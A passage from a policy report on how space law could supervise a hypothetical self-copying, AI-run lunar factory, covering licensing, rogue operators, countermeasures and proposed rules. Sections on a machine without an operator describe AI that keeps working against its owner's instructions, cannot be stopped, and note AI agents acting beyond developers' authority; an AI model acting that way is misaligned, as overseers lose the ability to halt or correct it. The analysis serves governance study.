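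To supervise an approved mission, the government may rely on limited reporting and periodic attestations, in which the company formally states that it is complying. Officials look more closely if the mission changes materially, there are credible signs that the company is breaking its commitments, or a security or safety concern arises. They can revoke the certificate if the company does not correct a breach.

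The Office of Space Commerce is still testing the scheme. In August its *Call For Interest* (2026) invited companies to join a pilot and warned that a pilot certificate on its own would have "no direct legal effect". Participants still need their FAA and FCC licences. The office's *Space Commerce Certification* page reports that the office chose four participants in November and has published the first version of its application form for comment.

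### The factory as an applicant

If the United States is State A and the company applies, its factory would be eligible, because the proposal lists lunar surface operations, resource use and in-space computing among the novel activities it might cover. One application can include several objects, even if they launch at different times, as long as the company can anticipate their activities when it applies.

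The first factory easily meets that test. The copies meet it only if the company can say in advance roughly how many there will be, where they will work and what they will do. A detailed ten-year plan might let one certificate cover all 1,024 factories. If the AI will choose the sites as it goes, the company cannot usefully anticipate the activities, and officials would have good reason to require a new application for each stage of expansion.

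The requirement to state an end date could be even more useful. A factory that keeps copying itself has no natural end date, so the company would have to choose one. That date would limit the number of copies, as the period in a Japanese mining plan would. The company would also have to report material changes, such as a new operating concept or a change to a safety-critical system. Replacing the AI that runs the factory would surely count as a material change.

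The department would then decide whether to amend the certificate or require a new one, but the proposal does not make the operator pause while it decides. If the company reported its change in year ten and the department took the full 180 days, the number of factories could grow from 1,024 to about 1,440 before the department decided. A condition that freezes replication during a review would prevent this growth.

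The first ground for refusal, inability to comply, best fits an uncontrollable factory. If the company could not show that a stop order would reach every copy, it could not credibly promise to end operations on a given date. The ground concerning international obligations would fit a von Neumann probe bound for another star, since the United States would be approving an activity it could not keep supervising. Refusing a license on the ground that the copies might use up the best ice sites would be much harder. The United States does not regard extraction as appropriation in itself, and an official would have to describe the harm as damage to foreign relations or as a breach that was likely, not just possible.

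The company would therefore most likely receive a certificate with conditions, which could include the built-in limits that reasonable supervision under Article VI calls for. These conditions would restrain the factory more than anything in current American licences does. But agencies would have to justify each condition, and the company could avoid them all by not applying for a certificate.

### What officials could do after landing

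A regulator that discovered a breach could act only indirectly. Revoking the certificate would not stop any machine, though it "could lead to" enforcement by other regulators. Withdrawing the radio licence, the most obvious penalty, might make matters worse. If the company obeyed and stopped transmitting, it could no longer command its factories, which might keep digging under their own software. The FCC would do better to keep the link open and order the company to send a stop command, but its authority to give that order is doubtful because its powers concern communications and debris.

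Supply flights offer better leverage. At 96 percent closure, the company would need about 4,100 tonnes of parts from Earth in the eleventh year, when its factories grow from 1,024 to 2,048. That would take 41 flights by landers carrying 100 tonnes each. If the flights leave from the United States, the FAA reviews their payloads and can block their launch. It would have to argue that chips, though harmless in themselves, threaten American obligations because of the factories they supply, which is plausible but untested. The leverage ends when the factories become self-sufficient, or sooner if the flights leave from a country that does not object.

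### Industry, critics and the legal doubts

Companies have good reason to want a single process. The FAA has 180 days to evaluate an application, but War on the Rocks explains that the count pauses when the agency needs more information and that consultation before the application has no time limit. Review of new projects can take years, which gives companies a reason to look for other regulators. Morgan Lewis' *OSC Moves Ahead with Certification Framework for Novel Commercial Space Missions* (2026) notes that the licensing gap has grown as business moves beyond communications, Earth observation and launches. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the certificate is expected to fill a "significant gap" in how the United States meets its treaty obligations. A company that builds a lunar plant without clear authorization also risks a government objection after it has spent the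 money.

Critics doubt that the process would achieve this. In *Does the Space Commerce Certification Create or Reduce Red Tape?* (2026), Clayton Swope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies warns that it could add to the uncertainty it is supposed to reduce. This could happen because the FAA and FCC may each decide how much weight to give the certificate. If they give it little, the company has one more application to complete. Haffey (2024) made a related objection to the 2023 bill, arguing that the Office of Space Commerce was an inexperienced regulator and that its proposed certification would examine the mission itself only superficially.

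The proposal also satisfies Article VI poorly. Under the treaty, private activities "shall require" authorization, but a company can choose not to seek this certificate. The FAA and FCC authorize parts of most missions, so the United States can argue that their licences together are enough. That argument is reasonable for a communications satellite but weak for a factory, whose main activity neither agency licenses. Periodic attestations are also a weak form of continuing supervision. Tardigrades reached the Moon aboard Beresheet because officials relied on what they were told, and a company whose factories had exceeded their permitted number would have a strong motive to sign a false attestation.

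The department's legal authority is also in doubt. It relies on its statutory mission to foster the growth of space commerce and on the office director's task of seeking the removal of legal obstacles to it. These provisions probably allow the office to run a voluntary process and issue advice. They are a weak basis for binding conditions, and since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Mondaq's *Cleared for Launch* finds a contradiction between the proposal's urgent case for acting without new rules and its insistence that participation is voluntary. The department could avoid legal challenges by keeping the certificate optional, but then it would not reach the companies that most need supervision.

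Only Congress can fully solve that problem. SpacePolicyOnline's *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026) concludes that the certificate "does not appear to be a complete solution". Brian Babin, who chairs the House science committee, has not taken a position on whether legislation is necessary. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, told the July hearing, "We have not yet landed on a solution — and we need to."

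### SpaceX's million satellites

The closest real case is SpaceX's plan for up to a million satellites that would do AI computing in orbit. The satellites would not copy themselves, but the fleet would be far larger than any before it, and SpaceX hopes eventually to make such satellites on the Moon. It applied to the FCC on 30 January 2026. FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) shows that SpaceX wanted orbits between 500 and 2,000 kilometres high. The satellites would communicate mostly by laser, with some radio provided it did not interfere with other users. SpaceX also asked the FCC to waive its deployment deadlines and the bond that companies normally post to guarantee they will build what they propose.

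SpaceX answered other parties' objections in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), arguing that the system would meet surging demand for AI computing. The FCC then told the company that its application lacked some of the orbital debris information that the rules require, and asked whether it wanted an approval conditional on supplying it later. SpaceX replied with an updated arrangement of orbits and explained that its earlier one had been "only representative". The FCC was therefore assessing a fleet whose layout the company had not settled. Officials reviewing the factory would face a harder version of the same problem, because the AI might choose the layout after launch.

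The FCC approved the application on 25 November, just under ten months after SpaceX filed it. According to Neenan (2026), in *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*, SpaceX must have the first satellite in orbit by November 2033, half of them by November 2038 and the whole fleet by November 2040. EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026) reports that the FCC granted only part of the application and deferred the rest. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, writes that the approved orbits run from 500 to 1,002 kilometres. Either SpaceX had narrowed its request by then or the FCC deferred the higher orbits.

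The approval limits SpaceX to one million satellites, a kind of limit that the mining statutes lack. If the company built some of them on the Moon, the radio licence would apply to those too. But the FCC is an awkward choice to supervise a system whose main danger is rapid growth, because its deadlines encourage rapid deployment. It sets them so that companies cannot reserve frequencies and orbits they do not use, and a company that builds too slowly can lose part of its licence. The FCC gave SpaceX 14 years, longer than the nine it has traditionally allowed for a full constellation, but did not exempt it from the deadlines.

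CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* describes the licence's spectrum restrictions, interference safeguards and deployment deadlines, and notes that questions about congestion remain. These conditions do not govern what the AI on the satellites may do. Other countries also had limited influence over the licensing decision. *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly* (Boucher, 2026) notes that the first satellites would fly just below Canadian ones. Canada could request consultation under Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty but could not block the licence.

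### Europe, Britain and China

The European Commission proposed an EU Space Act in June 2025, with common rules on safety, resilience and environmental sustainability that it planned to apply from 2030. National authorities would still authorize their own operators. Companies from outside the EU would have to comply if they offered space services there, a requirement the US government objected to. The rules would cover SpaceX's computing satellites if they served European customers, but not a lunar factory that sold nothing in Europe. The proposal contains no rules on self-replication, but it would impose heavier duties as constellations grow, with thresholds at 100 and 1,000 spacecraft. A regulator could set similar thresholds for factories. Starting from one factory, a system that doubled every year would pass the first threshold in year seven and the second in year ten.

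Britain has the broadest licensing requirement of the systems compared here. Its Outer Space Act 1986 and Space Industry Act 2018 cover launching a space object, operating one and "any activity in outer space". A British company would therefore need a licence to mine the Moon, even if its machines, such as copies made of lunar metal, were not legally space objects. Under the 1986 act, ministers can attach conditions, inspect equipment, order a company to stop an activity or dispose of an object, and go to court to enforce the order. Neither act mentions autonomy or replication, but the powers are wide enough to deal with both, provided that the company can still control its machines.

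China's clearest published rules are its 2002 interim measures on civil launch permits. They cover civil launches from Chinese territory and launches abroad of spacecraft owned by Chinese people or companies, which closes the gap that the FAA leaves open. They focus on the launch and create no separate permit for mining or manufacture. The Chinese state can also exert control because it owns the largest space companies and controls most launch sites. This may work better than a licence while the government wants restraint, but it offers little protection if the government wants the factory to grow.

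| System | What needs permission | Work on the Moon after landing | Autonomy or self-replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| US licences | Launch and re-entry, radio use, imaging of the Earth | Only the radio link with Earth | No specific rule |
| US certificate (pilot) | Nothing; companies choose to apply | Covered if the company applies | No specific rule; officials can add conditions |
| EU Space Act (proposed) | Space operations and services in the EU | Rules mainly concern Earth orbit | No rule on copying; duties grow with constellation size |
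| Britain | Launches, operating space objects, any activity in space | Covered | No specific rule; ministers can add conditions and order a halt |
| China (2002 measures) | Civil launches from China and launches abroad of Chinese-owned spacecraft | No separate permit | No specific rule |

### Do AI laws reach off the Earth?

AI statutes are another possible source of rules on autonomy. The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to anyone who puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also covers organisations established in the EU that use AI, and those outside it whose systems produce output for use in the EU. None of these tests depends on where the computer is, so if someone in Paris asked a question of a model running on a SpaceX satellite, the act would apply to the company that provided the model.

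The act would have much less effect on the factory. If State A were an EU country, the act would cover the company as a user of AI, but the act's list of high-risk uses includes areas such as hiring, policing, credit and infrastructure on Earth, not mining in space. If State A were outside the EU and the factory's output stayed on the Moon, the act would not apply to the company.

The developer in State C is a better target. Under the AI Act, companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. An introductory passage lists "self-replicating" models among these risks. The passage is about software, but in the factory case every new factory would contain another copy of the model. The developer might therefore have to examine how its model behaves when it runs thousands of machines with little supervision. However, the act defines systemic risk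 by its impact on the EU market, including through harm to the public, so the loss of an asteroid would be hard to include, though a serious danger to people on Earth would fit more easily.

Enforcement would also be limited to the developer. The Commission can fine it or make it withdraw the model from the EU market, but withdrawal would not delete a copy already running on the factory's own computers. China's 2023 measures on generative AI are even narrower. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they would not normally apply to a model that only operates mining equipment.

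## What if the operator ignores the law, or no human operator is left?

A licence restrains a company that applies for one and has something to lose by breaking it. The factory's owner might launch without permission or move to a country with looser rules. State A might back the company and break the treaty openly. Or the software might keep the machines digging after the company has lost control of them or gone out of business. In most of these cases, some government is still legally responsible, but enforcement requires someone who can stop the machines.

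### A company that launches without permission

In December 2017 the FCC refused to authorize four communications satellites that Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, wanted to test. They measured less than four inches on one side, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Don’t launch these tiny satellites, the FCC said* (2018), and the agency feared that other operators could not be sure of avoiding them. In its refusal letter, quoted in ARRL's *Launch of “SpaceBEEs” Unauthorized, FCC Tells California Technology Developer*, the FCC wrote that the satellites were too small for detection by the American tracking network to be "considered routine".

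A month later the satellites went up anyway on an Indian rocket. Swarm admitted this only after the FCC had found out, according to the agency's *In the Matter of Swarm Technologies, Inc* (2018). *FCC Fines Swarm $900,000 for Unauthorized Smallsat Launch* (Henry, 2018) reports that Swarm had also exchanged signals with the satellites for more than a week through ground stations in Georgia. Its chief executive, Sara Spangelo, had industry experience from working at Google and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to Fortune (2018).

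Swarm settled in December 2018. It paid $900,000, accepted a five-year compliance plan and agreed to notify the FCC before each launch for three years. The FCC withdrew its permission for four other satellites, but it did not question Swarm's fitness to hold licences, and it had already approved three more satellites that September. Commissioner Michael O'Rielly, in his statement, thought the penalty "probably not significant enough to deter future behavior" and expected the bad press to be a stronger deterrent. His colleagues had already rejected a lower figure that FCC staff had negotiated. SpaceX bought Swarm in 2021.

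The launch was still the best place to stop Swarm, but nobody checked whether it had a licence. Spaceflight, the company that arranged the flight, had relied on its customers to obtain their own licences, and it promised afterwards to verify them. A launch is therefore a useful point of control only if State B, or the firm selling the ride, asks for proof that State A has authorized the cargo. State B has a good reason to ask, since it could have to pay for any damage the cargo causes.

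After the launch, the FCC could put pressure on Swarm's money, staff and future licences. This worked because Swarm wanted to sell services in the United States and its four satellites could not build more. A company whose factory no longer needed cargo flights or customers would have much less to fear from a similar penalty.

### A company that moves to a lax or non-party state

The law is simpler for a lax country that has joined the Outer Space Treaty. It owes every duty in the treaty, and it breaches Article VI itself if it licenses the factory without examining it or never supervises it. A country that never joined owes only what general international law requires, so it matters how much of the treaty has become customary law. The same question would arise if State A left the treaty, which any party can do on a year's notice. The number of factories would double during that year.

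Jakhu and Freeland (2016), in *The Relationship between the Outer Space Treaty and Customary International Law*, argue that four of the treaty's central articles bind everyone. They say the principles in Articles I and II predate the treaty. The Soviet Union sent Sputnik over other countries in 1957 without asking permission, and there were no significant protests. After the Apollo 11 astronauts planted a flag on the Moon in 1969, an American delegate told the UN that no user of space could claim sovereignty there. For Articles VI and VII, on responsibility and liability, they cite the many national space laws and note that no state has expressly refused responsibility for its companies.

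Perry (2017), in *The Customary Status of the Outer Space Treaty*, replies that practice in Earth orbit does not necessarily make law for other worlds. He cites a 2014 judgment in which the International Court of Justice found that conduct in waters up to about 60 miles from the coast did not establish a rule for waters 120 to 200 miles out. He also asks whether states know enough about working on Mars that complying with the rules today should end their right to withdraw if those rules prove impractical there.

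Perry's objection is weak against the ban on appropriation, because the best evidence for that rule includes conduct on the Moon. It is stronger against the treaty's more detailed duties, such as opening a lunar base to visitors, which states have hardly ever had to perform. States' responsibility for companies falls in between, because national licensing laws are good evidence for it, but the silence of countries that have no space companies proves little.

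| Duty | Does it bind a non-party? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| UN Charter, including the ban on force | Yes, if it is a UN member | The Charter applies in space |
| No national appropriation; free use and access | Very probably | Consistent practice since 1957, including on the Moon |
| Responsibility for private companies | Probably, but lawyers disagree | Many national laws, few of them tested beyond Earth orbit |
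| Liability for damage | Probably in principle | The Liability Convention's claims procedure covers only its parties |
| Consultation, information and visits | Doubtful | Very little practice on other worlds |
| Registration | No | The convention binds only its parties |

A state that stays outside the treaty cannot demand visits or consultation under it, and Article VII provides for compensation only to parties. These disadvantages might worry investors in a lunar hotel, but they would matter less to the owner of a factory that mostly builds more factories.

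The company would still need a rocket, and nearly every country that can launch one has joined the treaty. The company might escape the law more easily by moving abroad after launch. State A would keep jurisdiction over the original factory as the State of registry, and both A and B would remain launching States. But the managers, servers and bank accounts would be abroad, so State A would have no practical way to control the people commanding the factory. State A could prevent this by making the original licence forbid any transfer of control without its consent.

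### A government that breaches openly

If State A itself declares that the factory's crater is its territory, nobody has to argue about whether the company's conduct counts as the state's. Under the International Law Commission's rules, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), State A must stop the violation, offer assurances against repetition if circumstances require them, and make full reparation. It cannot use its own statutes as an excuse.

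The rules also let any state in a group demand an end to the breach of a duty that protects the group's collective interest, even if that state has suffered no injury. Article II fits that description well. A country with no lunar programme could therefore call on State A to give up the crater, even though it would struggle to claim consultation under Article IX.

A breach that builds up through expansion is harder to date. Under Article 15 of the Commission's rules, a breach made up of a series of acts occurs with the act that completes it, and is then treated as having begun with the first act. If State A's use of the best ice sites became appropriation in year twelve, the earlier years of expansion could become part of the breach. State A would answer that Article 15 applies only to obligations that make the series itself wrongful, and Article II does not clearly do so.

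### A machine without an operator

AI agents have already acted outside their developers' authority in 2026, so it is reasonable to plan for a factory that operates against its owner's instructions.

If the company loses contact with its machines or control over them, the company and its activity still exist. On the majority reading of Article VI, State A remains responsible for what the machines do. State A might plead force majeure, which excuses a breach when an irresistible force or unforeseen event makes compliance materially impossible. But the plea fails if the state's own conduct contributed to the situation or if the state had accepted the risk. A government that licensed a self-copying factory without a tested way to stop it would probably lose on both counts. Even if the plea succeeded, State A might still have to compensate others for their losses.

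The case is harder when the company no longer exists, though the law usually provides for its property. Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, keeps a dissolved corporation in existence for three years so that it can settle its affairs. A liquidator could sell the factory, and the buyer would become the new operator. In England, whatever a dissolved company still owns passes to the Crown, which may refuse it. An unsold British factory could therefore briefly become government property, and Britain would then find it difficult to deny responsibility for it.

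If nobody takes over, Article VI has a gap. It covers national activities that governmental agencies or non-governmental entities carry on, and neither is running an abandoned factory. State A could argue that the machines are no longer anybody's activity. The better answer is that the machines are still carrying on the activity State A authorized, and that a duty to supervise would mean little if it ended when the supervised company went bankrupt. The Commission's rules support this answer, because a breach of a duty to prevent an event lasts as long as the event continues. A tribunal could accept this answer without deciding that the software was an entity. No state has yet had to argue the point.

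Liability depends less on the operator, because a launching State remains one after the company disappears. States A and B could therefore still have to pay for damage that the original factory caused. The copies made wholly of lunar material would still have no launching State, and now there would be no owner to sue either.

Other countries may not simply take over or dismantle an abandoned factory. Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty preserves ownership of objects in space and the registering country's jurisdiction over them, and it contains no rule on abandonment. Space law also has no equivalent of maritime salvage law, which rewards a stranger who saves a drifting ship. This is one reason nobody may clear away another country's dead satellites without permission.

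The Rescue Agreement, in the collection from the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, comes closest to imposing a duty to disarm a dangerous machine. If a state finds a space object it believes is hazardous, it can notify the launching authority, which must immediately take effective steps to remove the danger. But this provision covers objects that have come back to Earth, so State D would have to rely on State A's cooperation to deal with a factory in a lunar crater.

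The legal gap over machines built in space would help State D. If a copy made of lunar material is not a space object, no state has Article VIII jurisdiction over it, and State D would not need anyone's permission under that article to switch it off. State D might still have to respect the property rights of any surviving owner and the interests of other operators nearby.

### Could the AI be the responsible entity?

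One way to fill the gap would be to treat the AI itself as the non-governmental entity. Article VI does not define the term, and "entity" is broader than "company". But to hold a licence, own equipment or answer a claim, an entity normally needs legal personality, the status that lets people and companies have rights and duties. States decide who receives that status, and so far they have not given it to AI.

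In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, so that they could be responsible for the damage they caused. By 2020 the Parliament had moved away from this idea and stated that AI systems have no legal personality. Some American states have ruled it out by statute, including Idaho in 2022. Utah's 2024 law forbids its public bodies to recognise personhood in AI or astronomical objects.

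Supporters of legal personality for AI argue that it would give victims a defendant when no human is at fault, particularly if the AI had to hold insurance or reserve funds. Opponents answer that the people who profit from a machine could use its personality to avoid liability. The objection is persuasive in the factory case because the AI's only assets would be the factories. State D could win a judgment and collect only the machines it wanted to stop.

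An AI might also obtain something close to legal personality through company law. The American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that a person could form a limited liability company, bind it to follow a program's decisions and then resign, leaving a company with no human members. Other scholars doubt that the law allows this. If it did, Article VI would apply easily, because the company would be a non-governmental entity on some state's register. This would help to identify somebody to blame, and the state could dissolve the company or order it to stop, but neither step would halt a program that had no reason to obey.

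### What other states can do

State D would normally begin by requesting consultation and information and demanding that State A stop the interference. If it has suffered damage, it can present a claim under the Liability Convention, through a third state or the UN Secretary-General if the two countries have no diplomatic relations. The victims may instead sue in the courts of State A, the launching State. Those courts are the most likely to have real power over the company and could order it to transmit a stop command.

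No international court could do the same without State A's consent. Sandler thinks no spacefaring nation would accept supranational supervision of its space activities. Inspection also depends on consent. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect nuclear plants because states have signed agreements to admit its inspectors, but there is no such agency for the Moon. Article XII allows visits on celestial bodies, if the visiting country can get there, but it doesn't cover a copy in flight to an asteroid.

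If talking fails, State D may take countermeasures. These are acts that would normally breach a duty owed to State A, such as suspending a trade or launch agreement, but are lawful because State A broke the law first. Under the Commission's rules, State D must first call on State A to comply, announce its decision and offer to negotiate, although it can act urgently to preserve its rights. The measures must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. They may not involve force, and they must end when State A complies. The Commission deliberately left open whether a state that has not itself been injured may take countermeasures.

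State D needs no legal excuse to stop selling chips to the company, unless a treaty obliges it to sell them. While the factory depends on Earth, this may be the strongest measure short of force. Countermeasures are meant to persuade a government to comply, so they may not help against a runaway machine, because State A may already be willing to stop the factory but unable to do so.

The UN Security Council can go further. If it finds a threat to the peace, it can impose sanctions that bind all UN members, or authorize force. Since 2009 its resolutions have forbidden North Korea any launch that uses ballistic missile technology, including satellite launches, but North Korea has still put satellites into orbit several times. Any of the five permanent members can veto sanctions or the use of force, and three of them, the United States, China and Russia, are among the states most likely to be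 State A.

### Disabling another state's machine

State D might try to stop the machines itself, by sending them a command, jamming their radio links or destroying them. A command that pauses a factory and lets State A restart it is the most likely to qualify as a countermeasure. Destroying the factory would probably count as force, although lawyers disagree about damage to machines with nobody on board. If so, State D could justify it as self-defence only against an armed attack, and digging up ice is not one.

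The remaining argument is necessity. A state may breach a duty if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, provided that it does not seriously harm another state's essential interests and did not help to cause the situation. One example in the Commission's commentary is the *Torrey Canyon*, a tanker registered in Liberia that ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, in 1967. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no government protested.

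A runaway factory resembles the tanker in that its owner cannot deal with the danger and others will suffer from it. The main difficulty is that the peril must be imminent. A handful of factories threatens nobody's essential interests, and by the time thousands do, State D may be unable to stop them. In a 1997 dispute over a dam on the Danube, the International Court of Justice accepted that a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain and inevitable. State D could use that reasoning early if it had good evidence that the factories would keep doubling and that nobody could halt them. But the Court also required proof of more than a possible peril, and State A would dispute every forecast.

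### What can anyone detect beyond Earth orbit?

Launches from Earth are hard to hide because missile-warning satellites detect the heat of rockets. Tracking networks may be able to follow even very small objects near Earth. The FCC feared otherwise about Swarm's satellites, but Swarm's chief executive wrote in December 2018 that the American network and the company LeoLabs had "consistently tracked" all seven, as Henry reports. Tracking gets much harder farther out because the networks concentrate on the region near Earth.

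A factory on the Moon's surface would still be easy to see. NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter can photograph the surface at about half a metre per pixel, so a one-hectare site would be roughly 200 pixels wide. Photographing the dark polar craters that hold the ice takes more sensitive cameras, and the images are coarser. Pictures would show how many machines there were, but not what software they ran or whether anyone was controlling them.

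Activity on an asteroid would be much harder to detect. By 2025 astronomers had found fewer than half of the near-Earth asteroids wider than 140 metres, and a telescope on Earth could not make out a small factory on one. Radio signals might reveal it, but a machine that had stopped transmitting to Earth would give off few.

A government that detects a machine may still not know whose it is. In early 2022 the astronomer Bill Gray predicted that an old rocket stage would hit the Moon and identified it as SpaceX's. He then traced it to a Chinese mission, but China denied that the stage was its own. The stage struck the far side that March. In *Bright Moon*, Williams and Jardine (2023) expect attribution to become harder as more operators arrive, because the UN registration system misses much of what happens on and around the Moon. If machines build other machines, a government would also need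 evidence of which machines they descend from, perhaps in their design or software.

### Does the treaty system still work?

The astronomers Barentine and Venkatesan (2026), in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves*, argue that Cold War institutions no longer work. The treaty has no real means of enforcement, so it depends on goodwill, which they think is running out. They compare it to the League of Nations, which failed to prevent the Second World War. They also believe the American government is yielding to private companies on its Article VI duties.

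The reply is that states have largely kept to the treaty anyway. Sandler, who strongly criticizes its vagueness, describes the space treaties as the only rules that spacefaring nations "universally and consistently observe". CIGI's *Space Citizen* (2025), by the Australian space lawyer Cassandra Steer, finds the institutions strained but a foundation worth keeping. At the United Nations in April 2026, the American delegation called the current legal framework effective and saw no need for more binding agreements. Even Barentine and Venkatesan call the treaty "our best option to date".

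States have a good record of obeying the treaty, but they have mostly had little to gain by breaking it. Since 1967 no government has had an industry on the Moon to protect, and nobody could use the territory that governments gave up. A factory that doubled every year would be the first thing to make a breach of Article II very profitable. The record is therefore better evidence that states will avoid openly defying the treaty than that they will restrain a growing business whose legality they can plausibly defend. It is almost no help in predicting the behavior of a machine without an operator, because goodwill between governments does not affect what the machine does.

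### Why timing matters

| Stage | Who can stop the growth | How |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | States A and B | Refuse the licence or the launch |
| On the Moon, dependent on parts from Earth | States A and B, and the countries that supply chips | Give orders to the company or withhold parts |
| Self-sufficient, with the company in control | Mainly State A | Make the company send a stop command |
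| Self-sufficient, with nobody in control | Any state that can reach the machines | Disable them by radio or on site |

Before launch, one official can stop the whole system by refusing one application. Each later stage requires more cooperation, evidence or equipment. In the last stage, a single radio command might reach all the machines if they share a weakness and can still receive signals. Otherwise somebody has to deal with them individually, so the effort grows with their number.

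Suppose that State D and its allies could disable 100 factories a year, a generous assumption, and that the remaining factories doubled every year. If the allies began in year six, when there were 64 factories, the number would double to 128 and they would disable all but 28. They would finish the following year. If they began in year seven, with 128 factories, 156 would remain after the first year and 212 after the second, and the allies would never catch up. The legal steps described above could easily take longer than the one year between these starting dates.

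## What new rules have been proposed?

New rules would have to apply before a self-copying factory multiplies, because a one-year delay could decide whether other states can still stop it. Some proposals, including Li's liability reforms, the UN's draft principles on space resources and the American Space Commerce Certification, would repair one part of the present system. Others would introduce rules or bodies new to space law, such as guidelines on AI, an interplanetary regulator, a limit on how often a machine may copy itself, or a cap on how much of the solar system people may use. A few writers think people should not expand into space on a large scale.

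### Guidelines on AI

The International Institute of Space Law working group on AI considered amending the Outer Space Treaty. Under Article XV, any party may propose an amendment, which takes effect once a majority of the parties accept it, which currently means 59 of 116. It binds only the states that have accepted it, so State A could stay under the old rules by not accepting it. The group thought an amendment unrealistic in the short term and recommended soft law instead.

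One proposal is for the UN General Assembly to pass a resolution on AI in space, building on its March 2024 resolution on trustworthy AI. The Legal Subcommittee of the UN space committee would also put AI on its agenda, hold informal consultations and then set up a working group to draft guidelines. Until the guidelines were ready, governments could write their own AI requirements, such as testing before launch, into licences.

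The group suggests that the guidelines call for a person either to take part in an AI system's decisions or to monitor the system. Designers would have to be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch off a system that showed it. Operators would register AI components with an international body and share information about what they can and cannot do. Another international body might monitor compliance.

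The best argument for this approach is the precedent of the UN's 2007 guidelines on space debris. They are not legally binding, but many governments have since written them into national rules. The group hopes guidelines on AI would spread the same way.

But debris is an easier problem because every satellite operator suffers from it. A company with a self-copying factory gains from each copy, while others bear most of the losses. Soft law has also failed before. The European Union began work on a code of conduct for space in 2007, but talks in New York in 2015 ended without agreement and the EU did not revive the code. The working group would like a future version to include rules on AI.

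The report responds that even voluntary guidelines can help a tribunal decide who was at fault for an accident. The guidelines would do little to limit the factory's growth, because none of them restricts the number of copies. The report presents the study group's views, not a formal position of the institute.

### An interplanetary regulator

Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, and the lawyer Chase Hamilton want stronger institutions, mainly to deal with contamination and asteroid impacts, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Future of Interplanetary Risk Regulation*. They would extend planetary protection to contamination between worlds other than Earth, and to Earth life that changes in space and then comes back. New institutions would assess the risk of collision for any celestial body, evaluate missions to move one, coordinate responses to threats and oversee asteroid-deflection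 technology.

Such an institution would review the factory if one of its copies pushed an asteroid towards the Moon to mine it there, but probably not if a copy dismantled an asteroid in place.

National regulators are badly placed to handle these risks. A country that deflects an asteroid could reduce the danger to itself but increase it for others, and its regulator has little reason to consider that added danger. Wiener and Hamilton also point out that countries with new space programmes may struggle to enforce the planetary protection policy.

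The main objection is that powerful states dislike giving up authority. In *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023), the astrobiologist Haqq-Misra expects some or all of the major spacefaring states to oppose any new organisation with jurisdiction over their activities. He calls this a working hypothesis, based mainly on how states have governed Antarctica and the oceans.

States accept international bodies with narrow technical tasks. They let the International Telecommunication Union coordinate radio frequencies because interference harms everyone, and since 2014 they have shared asteroid warnings through an advisory network. A regulator that dealt only with collisions might succeed, since hardly any country gains from an impact. A regulator that could close a profitable mine would face much more resistance.

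### Agreements that wait for a trigger

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, want states to agree now on rules that would take effect later. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean a period in which AI does the work of human researchers and compresses perhaps a century of technological progress into less than a decade. They worry that a country or company with a temporary lead could use it to seize resources in space and so dominate everyone else without fighting. They compare this to Russia, which expanded its territory about fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours.

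States could ban the use of space resources, require UN approval for it or simply agree on norms. The rules might apply only once an intelligence explosion had begun, or once the space economy had grown to 1 percent of the size of the Earth's. To use the first condition, states would need to define when an intelligence explosion begins. As a general marker, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest the point at which AI has automated half of machine-learning researchers' labour. They also propose requiring a high degree of international consensus before anyone sends a mission beyond the solar system.

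A conditional rule places little burden on anyone if the condition never arises, so a company planning one small lunar mine would have no reason to oppose it. There is also an argument for agreeing early. If a country has a 20 percent chance of winning the race to superintelligence, and the winner would take everything, the country could agree in advance to accept a guaranteed 20 percent instead. The average share is the same, but most governments would prefer the guarantee, because the first fifth of an enormous fortune is worth more to them than the last. If the value of a share rises with its square root, the guarantee is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while the gamble is worth only 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Once the race is over, the winner no longer has this reason to share.

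*Space governance*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, makes a related argument about claims to other stars. Governments care less about gains in the far future than humanity as a whole should, so they lose little today by giving up such claims, and doing so lets them show that they are cooperative. The guide adds that this may not hold in practice.

The 1 percent trigger would work badly in the factory case. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so 1 percent is about $1.2 trillion. If each factory earned $5 million a year, as in the earlier example about compensation, reaching that total would take 240,000 factories. The system would have that many shortly before year eighteen, about four years after it had filled all the best sites on the Moon. Counting existing space business would bring the date forward by only about half a year. A factory that sold nothing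 and only built more factories might never set off the trigger, but satellite companies could set it off without anyone mining anything. 80,000 Hours cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that the private space industry could be worth more than $1 trillion by 2040. A trigger based on the number of machines or tonnes of material would track the danger better than one based on money.

Such an agreement is also harder to keep than to sign. Once the trigger is reached, everyone knows who is ahead, and the leader has a motive to dispute the measurement or withdraw. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that making commitments credible is very difficult, but hope AI will help states verify and enforce them. Without that help, an advance agreement would mainly make a breach obvious. That would still have some value, because MacAskill and Moorhouse expect other countries to be more willing to intervene early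 against a clear violation.

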